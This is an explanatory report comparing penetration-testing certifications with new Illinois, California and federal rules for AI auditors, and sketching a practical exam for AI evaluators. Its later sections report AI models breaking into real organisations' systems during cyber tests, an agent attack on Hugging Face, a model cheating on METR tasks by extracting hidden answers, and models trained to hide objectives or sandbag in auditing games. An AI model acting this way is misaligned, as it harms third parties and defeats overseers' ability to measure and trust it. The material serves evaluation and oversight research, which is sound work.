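Candidates can take the CEH exam at a test centre or at home. A proctor watches home candidates by webcam and makes sure they have no notes, phone or second monitor within reach, according to Training Camp's *CEH v13 Exam Structure*. EC-Council runs a continuing-education scheme for its certificate holders.

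The written CEH examination doesn't require candidates to break into a system. EC-Council has a separate, optional practical examination, with 20 challenges in six hours, according to ghoulsec's study notes, *CEH V13 (Master Edition)*.

### Almost 24 hours in a laboratory

OffSec sets no entry requirements for the OSCP+. The exam has six machines. Three stand alone and are worth 20 points each, half for getting in and half for taking full control. The other three form a small company network worth 40 points, where candidates start with a username and password, as if an attacker had already stolen them. Anyone who scores nothing on that network fails, because the other machines are worth only 60 points in total.

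Candidates prove each success by copying out the contents of a file stored on the machine. They then write a report that would let a competent reader repeat every step. A candidate can lose the points for a machine if the report is poor. Good writing can't earn points, though tidy paperwork could on the ASNT checklist.

A proctor supervises every examination remotely. OffSec bans mass vulnerability scanners and tools that carry out attacks automatically, because it wants to test the candidate's own skill. Candidates who fail must wait four to 12 weeks to try again, according to Coursera. Those who pass receive both the OSCP, which never expires, and the OSCP+, which lasts three years, according to HackerDNA's *OSCP+ Roadmap 2026*.

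The examination resembles a blind test with planted flaws, except that candidates know every machine has a way in. Unlike in the nuclear tests, a false call only wastes time, because a mistaken idea doesn't lead to the file. A working tester may spend days on a server with no serious weakness and has to decide when to stop looking.

### CREST and the British government's scheme

CREST intends the CRT for people with about three years' experience and the CCT INF for those with five or six. CRT candidates must first pass an entry-level examination.

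The CRT tasks have short, fixed answers, such as a code word stored on a machine, so a computer can mark them. The infrastructure part has five sections worth 20 marks each. Someone with full marks on three sections and none on the other two would pass that part. The certificate lasts three years, and people who fail can try again after eight weeks.

The CCT INF includes a written scenario on planning a test, judging the risks and writing up findings for a client, which CREST's assessors mark by hand. Before 2024, candidates took the practical examination in hotels, on their own laptops, with a CREST assessor to check the set-up. They now use a supplied machine at one of more than 1,000 commercial test centres, where the invigilator needs no technical knowledge. This makes the examination easier to reach and probably harder to cheat in, but less like the job, where testers choose their own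 tools. The scenario also no longer has a hands-on part, so report-writing is now tested separately from finding weaknesses.

Under a scheme called CHECK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to test British public-sector systems and critical infrastructure. The NCSC used to accept an examination pass as proof of a tester's competence, but team leaders now also need a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, which takes non-technical skills into account. Their deadline was March 2025, and other team members had until March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*.

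To keep the title, testers must pass a recognised technical examination every three years, the same interval as the nuclear industry's test for stress corrosion cracks. They must also do 75 hours of professional development in that time, although the Council was still working out the details when CREST described the rule in *NCSC (CHECK)*.

The NCSC also sees some of the testers' real work. Under its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), companies must have the right to give the NCSC a copy of every CHECK report, and they must act on its feedback. A company applying to join must submit two recent reports by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme, another examination provider. A reviewer can spot a muddled explanation or an implausible risk rating in a report, but not a weakness the tester overlooked.

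### When examination tasks leak

In August 2020, files about CREST's examinations appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Many carried the branding of NCC Group, a large British testing company and CREST member. One offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to *NCC Group's internal training data* in Computing.

CREST updated the examinations and appointed an outside investigator. Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, reported that 25 of about 400 files had content that caused concern. The investigator found that some NCC Group staff and candidates had broken confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and someone else had made notes based on them.

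The investigator found no evidence that any candidate had gained an advantage. This is only mildly reassuring, because an advantage would be hard to detect at least six years later, especially among candidates whose company trained them well anyway. The case was also awkward for CREST because the chair of its British branch, who took no part in the investigation, was an NCC Group director. A panel from CREST's executive, which its member companies elect, then made the recommendations. CREST imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group but did not expel it.

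A leak damages a laboratory examination more than a multiple-choice one because the laboratory examination has far fewer tasks. One leaked CEH question is worth 0.8% of the marks, while one leaked OSCP+ machine can be worth 20%. A candidate who knew how to take over one of the stand-alone machines would need only 50 of the remaining 80 points to pass. A candidate who knew two of them would need only 30 of the remaining 60.

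OffSec's *Academic Policy*, updated in June 2026, makes everything about its exam machines confidential, even the candidate's own report. OffSec can revoke all of an offender's certificates and ban them for life, but it has to identify the offender first. In the CREST cheating scandal, nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021). Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tasks.

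### Certificates that age

Computer networks have changed a great deal in the past 30 years, whereas a crack in a steel pipe looks much the same. CREST's 2024 revision gave more weight to cloud services and added Apple's macOS operating system. In November 2024, OffSec revised the company-network part of its OSCP examination and stopped awarding up to ten bonus points. An OSCP certificate earned ten years ago is still valid, so an employer needs to ask when the holder passed.

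Frequent revision keeps an examination relevant but makes it harder to validate. By the time a researcher had followed enough candidates into work, the certifying body might have replaced the examination they took.

### AI assistants in the examination room

OffSec bans AI chatbots in all its examinations except the OSEE. OffSec compares using them to getting help from another person and says that typing a task into a chatbot discloses confidential material. For the OSCP+, the ban also covers the 24 hours for writing the report. Candidates don't have to turn off AI features that work without prompting, such as the summaries above Google's search results.

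TCM Security, another American certifying company, takes the opposite approach. Its *AI Tools and Certification Exams* allows candidates to use AI if they explain in their report where, why and how they used it, but they must still show their own understanding. The company argues that a complete ban would make its examinations unlike normal practice, since testers now use these tools at work. But a candidate who relies on a chatbot for most of the reasoning has an obvious reason not to disclose it.

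Banning AI makes sense if the certificate is meant to show what a person can do alone. Allowing it tests the person and the tool together, much as the nuclear rules require examiners to use qualified equipment. But the tool may now do most of the work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI systems on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best AI system outscored nine of the ten people, and newer models are more capable than the ones it used.

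Only 82% of the weaknesses that system reported were valid, whereas eight of the ten people reported no invalid ones. An examination that allows AI could therefore test whether candidates catch the tool's invalid findings, which OffSec largely ignores in its scoring.

### Breaking in and judging the risk

A customer needs to know which weaknesses to fix first. The NCSC requires CHECK companies to rate each weakness by combining its technical severity with the harm it could do to that customer and any protections already in place. A serious flaw on an isolated test server may matter less than a modest one in the payroll system. Companies must also agree with the customer beforehand on what to test, and tell the customer if a requested test would be of little use.

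Lin and colleagues' data suggest that this kind of judgement is difficult even for people who are good at finding weaknesses. They list each professional's severity rating for a weakness beside the final rating, which followed a scoring system they had developed in consultation with the university. The two ratings agree for only about six in ten valid findings. Where they differ, the professional's rating is usually too low. One professional gave an informational rating to a weakness that the researchers rated critical, and two others gave a critical rating to a weakness that the researchers rated low.

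The final ratings are also a matter of judgement, and the professionals had only about ten hours to learn the network. But in each of these cases the professional had found a real weakness, and the wrong rating would not have affected the score in an examination that counted only break-ins. Of the four examinations in the table, the CCT INF tests this judgement most directly, through its written scenario.

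### Reputation in place of validation

No known study links the CEH, the OSCP or CREST's examinations to the quality of real penetration tests. Lin and colleagues came closest, because they had ten professionals test the same network. Each reported between 3 and 13 valid weaknesses, and the group found 49 different ones, so even the most productive tester missed about three quarters of them. The researchers asked about certificates when recruiting, but ten people are too few to show whether any certificate predicts results.

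Reputation and employer demand have taken the place of validation for these examinations. *EC-Council CEH*, in the training catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a five-day course for government staff, soldiers and contractors who must meet the Defense Department's qualification rules, with the option to take the CEH exam on the last day. In Britain, CHECK is mandatory for public-sector systems that hold classified data, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025). NCC Group's job advertisement *Check Team Leader* acknowledges that accreditation needs may drive demand for the company's services.

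Certifying bodies also rely on one another's reputations. In *I passed the CREST CPSA*, Scharf says that because he already held the OSCP, he only had to pass CREST's entry-level paper to receive the CRT, without sitting the CRT exam itself. This is convenient for testers, but it doesn't show that either certificate predicts good work.

The NCSC and CREST could use records they already have or can obtain to check whether people with higher examination marks write better reports. Every CHECK report names its author, and CREST has candidates' marks for each part of its examinations. To find out what testers miss, the NCSC could send a second team to re-examine a sample of the same systems, as CMS does with nursing homes.

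## What is now asked of AI auditors and evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has created a register of AI auditors and a separate scheme for organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. None of these laws requires a written or hands-on examination. They describe competence in general terms. In Illinois the developer judges whether an auditor is competent when hiring one, and under California's register the audit firm judges this when choosing its team.

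Nobody has carried out an audit under these laws yet, so there are no results to compare with auditors' qualifications. The evidence consists of legal texts, policy papers and interviews, which show what lawmakers want and what practitioners think of it, but not whether the requirements produce good auditors.

### Auditing procedures and testing models

Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay the release if the model scores too high. An AI auditor would check that the test took place, that the right people saw the results and that nobody released the model early. An AI evaluator would design and run the test, and work out whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. The auditor could find every record in order even if the test was too weak to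 reveal anything.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) makes a similar distinction. A compliance audit establishes whether an organisation has completed certain processes or met legal requirements, while a technical audit examines a system's inputs and outputs, for example to measure accuracy or bias. People in the field often use "audit" for both, so a law or certificate with that word in its title may cover only one of them, and most current rules cover procedures.

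| Rule | Work it covers | What it requires on competence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditing a developer's compliance with the Act | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of using experts in frontier-model safety | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditing the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law | The team must have the necessary knowledge and skills between them | Auditors must register from 2029 |
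| California SB 813 | Assessing the risks of an AI system or model | The state must set criteria by 2028 and consider the staff's technical expertise | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Auditing a developer's compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards | A federal licence, with qualifications still to be decided | Discussion draft |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditing and certifying an organisation's AI management system | The certification body must meet requirements on its staff's competence | International standard |

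### Yearly audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires audits of large AI developers, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill from before final passage, applies the audit rule to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, counting their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

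These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether they have done so, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method. The lead auditor signs it, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Because the report names individuals, outsiders could at least look up their backgrounds.

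The bill requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It does not specify what counts as demonstrating competence or to whom it must be demonstrated. An audit firm might cite experts it hired for an earlier job. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary of the signed Act, calls the competence requirements "detailed", but they are brief compared with those for weld inspection, where TWI Certification specifies the number of welded samples and the pass mark.

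Auditors are entitled to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer may make them read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

The Act treats outside evaluators differently from auditors and sets no competence requirement for them. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had described its outside testing accurately without having to judge whether the testers were competent.

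### A register in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. Under AB 1405, from January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who only tests what a model can do would probably not have to register.

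To register, an auditor gives the agency basic business details, a description of its services in up to 500 words and a list of any relevant certifications or accreditations. The law sets no minimum for that list. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. Customers will be able to see which certificates an auditor holds, but will have to find out elsewhere what the auditor did to earn them.

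Auditors must also submit their standard operating procedure and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. This is unusual, because few of the certifying bodies described in earlier sections publish evidence that their examinations predict good work. However, auditors who make no such claims don't have to provide an explanation, and those who do may redact trade secrets.

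The law requires an audit team as a whole to have the knowledge, skills and abilities to perform the audit, including any specialised expertise. A lawyer, an accountant and a machine-learning engineer could qualify together even if none of them would alone. This suits a job with several parts, but it means registration is no evidence of what any individual on the team can do. The agency may adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could probably require an examination later without a new law.

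Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting the law's standards on independence and competence for this kind of engagement. Those rules include a duty of professional competence, and accountants have long experience of auditing controls. But an accountancy licence is no evidence that its holder can tell a sound model test from a poor one.

Before passing the bill, lawmakers loosened its rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply the day after it ends. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must still wait 12 months before working on the audit.

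The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may investigate and remove the auditor from the register, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. They must also state in each report what they did not assess and where they lacked access or evidence. These statements would help an investigator tell careless work from work the company obstructed.

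As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, lists four California bills whose requirements for outside AI audits were removed during the legislative process. One of them became the state's main law on frontier AI. The register will therefore regulate a service that few companies have to buy, at least at first.

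### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 comes closer to covering people who test models. It creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for that assessment. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop the criteria.

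Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the organisation can assess risks, has enough technical expertise on staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. All of this can be done on paper, and the law does not require applicants to show that they can find a known problem in a model. However, the agency writes the application requirements and could add such a test.

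The designation belongs to the organisation, so it is more like accreditation than certification of persons. If the three people who impressed the agency leave, the organisation remains designated unless the agency acts. The organisation must report changes to its application only once a year, so the agency might not learn of their departure for many months.

The agency must convene working groups to help it identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know a lot about how models fail, but they will also help decide who is fit to assess their employers. An earlier draft gave the work to a seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge auditing methods across health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field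 that uses AI. The same objection applies to any single examination for AI auditors.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the law gives developers less reason to do so than its early drafts did. In the first version that covered AI, a developer whose model had been certified could use the certificate as a defence in a lawsuit over harm the model caused. A later version created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit carried out to one of the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

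That change will probably reduce demand for assessments. It also reduces the damage a lenient assessor can do. If a certificate had protected developers from lawsuits, they would have had good reason to seek out the most lenient assessor.

### Proposals for a licence

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's analysis, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the Act's requirements. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year.

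The organisation would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's safety framework, risk monitoring and mitigations were adequate. To judge whether a safeguard is adequate, an auditor has to understand how it could fail. The draft leaves the Center to decide how an organisation would prove it can do this.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own proposal the same month. The proposal would require developers to work with at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report, and would publish a review of the report's analytical rigour, including any disagreement with its main claims. Anthropic also suggests that the government explore a licensing system for evaluators.

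This task falls between the two jobs. The evaluator mostly reads evidence the developer produced, as an auditor does, but needs enough technical skill to see where a test result does not support the conclusion. This is like reading ultrasonic data that someone else recorded.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called in June for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Two years earlier, the company expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wrote that it was not yet obvious what testing would be appropriate or effective. Neither proposal settles what "qualified" means, and a company that evaluators will examine has an interest in how the word is defined.

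### The standard for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006 covers organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its work with AI. Such a certificate does not guarantee that a particular model is safe.

The final draft, from ISO/IEC (2025), puts the requirements on competence in clause 7. They fall into four main parts:

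- Clause 7.1 sets generic competence requirements and deals with how to determine the criteria for competence.
- Clause 7.2 deals with choosing auditors, the people who review audit reports and the person who leads the audit.
- Clause 7.3 covers the use of outside technical experts.
- Clause 7.4 covers personnel records.

These requirements apply to the certification body, which has to staff its audits with competent people. Auditors do not receive a personal certificate under the standard. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024, covers bodies that certify individuals. The certification body may bring in an outside expert on a subject its own auditors don't know well, but the quality of the audit then depends partly on whether the auditors realise they need one.

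An annex sets out how many auditor days an audit should take. It starts from the number of people involved in the company's AI life cycle and then allows adjustments. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many people an auditor must interview and how many records there are to read. But a team of 20 can build a system that needs months of evaluation, so headcount is a poor guide to how long it takes to test a model.

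Individuals can also buy their own credentials. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found several certifications for people who do this work but considered their quality hard to establish. None came from a body accredited by UKAS, the British accreditation service. An employer comparing two AI audit certificates should first find out whether candidates had to test a model or only answer questions about auditing.

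### Who pays the auditor

In both states, the company under examination can choose and pay its auditor. Illinois forbids developers from making the payment or its amount depend on the result. It also forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates on the same condition, and AB 1405 states that reasonable compensation is not in itself a conflict of interest.

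These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. Auditors can still hope to be hired again the next year, and Illinois requires a new audit every year. The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that this hope can matter a great deal, but neither state has adopted the trial's random assignment or repeat measurements.

Groves and colleagues call an audit "third-party" only if the auditor has no contract with the organisation being audited, for example because a government appointed the auditor. If the organisation hires the auditor, they call the audit "second-party", though they add that the line is not always clear in practice. By their definition, Illinois's "third party" auditors are second-party auditors.

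Evaluators can also receive financial support in other forms, such as free access to models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the attack came about. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

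METR probably could not have done the work without that access, and getting it free does not show that the findings were biased. But few non-profits could pay such a bill, so a developer that gives free access to some evaluators and not to others can influence who can investigate it. The evaluators also relied on a tool made by the company they were investigating. California's two laws contain general rules on financial interests but do not mention free use of a model.

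Anthropic's framework suggests government funding or a pool of money from several sources, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. A pool would remove much of the pressure to please a particular client, provided that the client could not choose which evaluators the pool pays. If developers supplied most of the money, evaluators might still hesitate to criticise industry-wide practices.

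### Whether to create a profession

The British government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It could certify or register individuals, certify the processes they use, or accredit the firms they work for. In September 2025 it chose to start with individuals.

The UK market for AI assurance was large and poorly understood. More than 524 companies provided AI assurance, and the sector employed an estimated 12,500 people. Firms reported difficulty finding staff with the full range of skills, and it was unclear what those skills were. The government cited a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

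The first step in the British plan is a consortium that includes existing professional bodies. In its first year, the consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework and map the information that assurance providers need from their customers. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps beginning with AI auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. The government pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards professional titles that penetration testers now need for some government work. The government thought that immediately setting up a regulated professional body "may be premature".

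For *Going pro?*, a project of the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply them. They supported certification but were divided on who should provide it, and some warned that it might not make practice consistent enough to be more effective.

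Fifteen interviews can show what practitioners disagree about but not how common each view is. Neither document compares certified AI auditors with uncertified ones. The case for a profession is based mostly on the experience of older occupations, which is mixed. Weld inspectors have had certificates for decades, yet many experienced, certified examiners failed a realistic blind test on their first attempt.

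A certificate can also come too early for the methods it covers. The British government argued against certifying assurance processes because best practice is still emerging. It said a certificate might imply agreement where there is none, and firms might be slow to change a certified process when a better one appeared. It also worried about cost. Certifying cybersecurity products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed away because of the expense.

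These objections apply to people as well as processes. An examiner needs to know the right answer to mark a paper, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure many of the abilities they are asked to test for. A written exam from 2026 could reward candidates for defending a method that their colleagues have abandoned by 2028. The objection is weaker for auditors of procedures, who rely on older skills such as tracing a decision through records and noticing missing documents.

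The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations cited the field's immaturity in arguing against AB 1405, calling the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee. They wanted auditors to be independent professionals with appropriate certification, held to clear standards and accountable for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them.

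Lawmakers who wait for certified auditors before requiring audits may wait a long time. Few people will pay for training and an examination when nobody has to hire them afterwards, and the people Groves and colleagues interviewed expected regulation to be one of the main forces behind professionalisation. Illinois has set a date for required audits without waiting for certification. Its first auditors will have to rely on reputation, as penetration testers largely do, and the state will have little way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

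Certification could also shut out capable people who have no interest in joining a profession. Some of the best-known discoveries about automated systems came from outsiders who didn't need anyone's permission to investigate. According to the committee's analysis, journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, gave Black people higher risk scores than comparable white people. In 2020, ordinary Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, which Twitter later confirmed.

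California's register does not seem to apply to such people, since it covers audits of internal controls on behalf of someone else. The greater risk is that a developer required to give certified evaluators access may feel free to refuse everyone else, including a graduate student who has found a new way to make models misbehave. A scheme could reduce this risk by letting people qualify through work they have already done, without requiring a course or years of experience. OffSec already lets anyone attempt its penetration-testing exam.

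Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, because someone who assesses AI in finance needs different knowledge from someone who assesses it on social media. The same reasoning supports separate tracks for auditing procedures and testing models. A certifying body could then offer an examination for auditors fairly soon and revise the one for evaluators as methods change. Separate certificates would also make it harder for a firm to present someone who has only reviewed paperwork as qualified to test a model.

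## What a hands-on examination for AI evaluators could contain

An examination for people who test AI models needs tasks whose results an examiner can check. Problems that became known in 2026 suggest five such tasks, and the older occupations suggest how to score them.

| Task | What the candidate would do | What the examiner would score |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a test environment safely | Inspect a prepared environment before any model runs in it | Planted faults found, and false calls |
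| Getting a model's full performance | Test a model that can do better than it first appears | The share of the hidden performance recovered |
| Spotting broken test items | Sort test items into sound and broken, with reasons | Broken items found, and false calls |
| Reading transcripts for cheating | Mark the steps, if any, where a model cheated | Cheating found, and false calls |
| Stating uncertainty | Report on results that include disputed runs | Correct ranges, and probabilities that match the facts |

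Researchers built most of the suitable test material to compare auditing techniques or automated monitors. The idea that it could also be used to certify people is an inference from the older occupations, as are the scoring methods in the table.

### Five tasks from recent problems

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find secret text on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left a connection open (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A model got into a real system in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The earliest incidents were in April, about three months before the review.

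Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented this, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs during the run and reading more of the transcripts. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models offline.

An examiner could plant similar faults in a sealed environment, such as a route to a mock internet, instructions that misdescribe the network, and a fictional company that shares its name with a real one. The candidate would have to find them before running any model. Ultrasonic examiners use much the same skill when they check that a weld matches the plan. To reproduce a misunderstanding between two organisations, the task would also have to require the candidate to ask the supplier who had checked what.

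An evaluator also has to make sure a low score reflects the model and not the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals and faults in tool use. An evaluator who counted all of those runs as failures could underestimate the model. Models also stop early. In one run from a collection of transcripts published by METR (2025), a model stopped with half its budget unused, although people and other models had completed the same task.

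To score this skill, the examiner needs a model whose true ability is known. Researchers can make one by training a model to do badly unless its input contains a password. Suppose the model solves 40% of problems without the password and 70% with it, and a candidate who doesn't have the password gets it to solve 61%. The candidate has recovered 21 of the 30 hidden percentage points, or 70%.

Sometimes the test items are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with hidden automated tests that decide whether a model's code passes. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in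 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty despite the original review. Some tests required function names or checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the set's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. The best models had scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests are too weak to catch incomplete work. Candidates sorting sound tasks from broken ones should therefore look for faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them.

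Cheating by the model can change a result even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) got very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
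|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is partly why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's result depended on finding the cheating in the transcripts and reporting the result honestly, and an examiner could test these two skills separately. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. An examiner could give candidates the raw data, including the disputed runs, and ask for a one-page report. The three estimates follow from the data, so the examiner could check them exactly. A candidate who reported only the 11.3-hour estimate would mislead the reader,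 even though that estimate follows METR's standard method.

### Models with planted flaws

An examination could use a model trained to have a known hidden flaw, much as a weld inspection test uses a sample with a planted crack. Researchers call a blind test on such models an auditing game.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of doing what the people who set the task wanted. Three of the teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the evaluator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model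 has learned to hide in its replies. The game included no models specially made without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often teams would report one that wasn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added clean models, and the evaluators did much worse. One team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed what they could do, and three clean ones. To mislead the evaluators into flagging clean models, the team trained one of them to switch languages while reasoning and another to overuse double negatives.

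A second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, and then another 80 in which it could also train the models. It judged one model correctly at the first stage and two at the second, whereas tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. At the first stage, the team said all three clean models were sandbagging and named one of the two sandbagging models as the only one fit to deploy.

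The team gave a probability for each model, which makes it possible to score how well it judged its own uncertainty. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. At the first stage, the team gave the clean models probabilities of 92%, 91% and 95%, and the flawed ones 25% and 93%:

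(0.92² + 0.91² + 0.95² + 0.75² + 0.07²) / 5 = 0.63

At the second stage, the score improved to 0.45, but answering 50% for every model would still have scored better. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. The rules may have encouraged this, because the team could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least 90% and every clean one no more than 50%. Under the Brier score, candidates do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

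Training was the most useful technique. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question restored their full performance. But some clean models also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An examination could therefore ask candidates to judge separately how well a model can perform and whether it was sandbagging.

*AuditBench* is a larger set, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model in four different ways. They then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools and submit ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool.

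An examiner could not use this scoring for people, because someone who had read the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without examining the model. That is a higher score than the best tool achieved. Every model in the set also has a planted flaw, so an examination would have to add clean models and limit false calls.

### The cost of a full examination

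An examination could include ten flawed models and ten clean ones, and require candidates to find at least eight of the flaws and wrongly flag no more than two clean models. By the binomial formula used for nuclear tests, an evaluator who finds 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of clean models would pass about 86% of the time. A candidate who tossed a coin for each model would pass about once in 330 attempts.

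At three days per model, each candidate would need 60 working days, or 12 weeks, to evaluate 20 models. Three days is only illustrative and may be too low. Taylor and colleagues' evaluators spent 240 person-hours on five models, or six eight-hour days per model, and still misjudged three of them. At that pace, 20 models would take 120 days. By comparison, penetration testers finish the OSCP+, including the report, in two days.

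Halving the number of models would save 30 days, but luck would affect the results more, as it does in the shorter nuclear tests. Dropping the clean models would also save 30 days, but then anyone who called every model flawed would pass.

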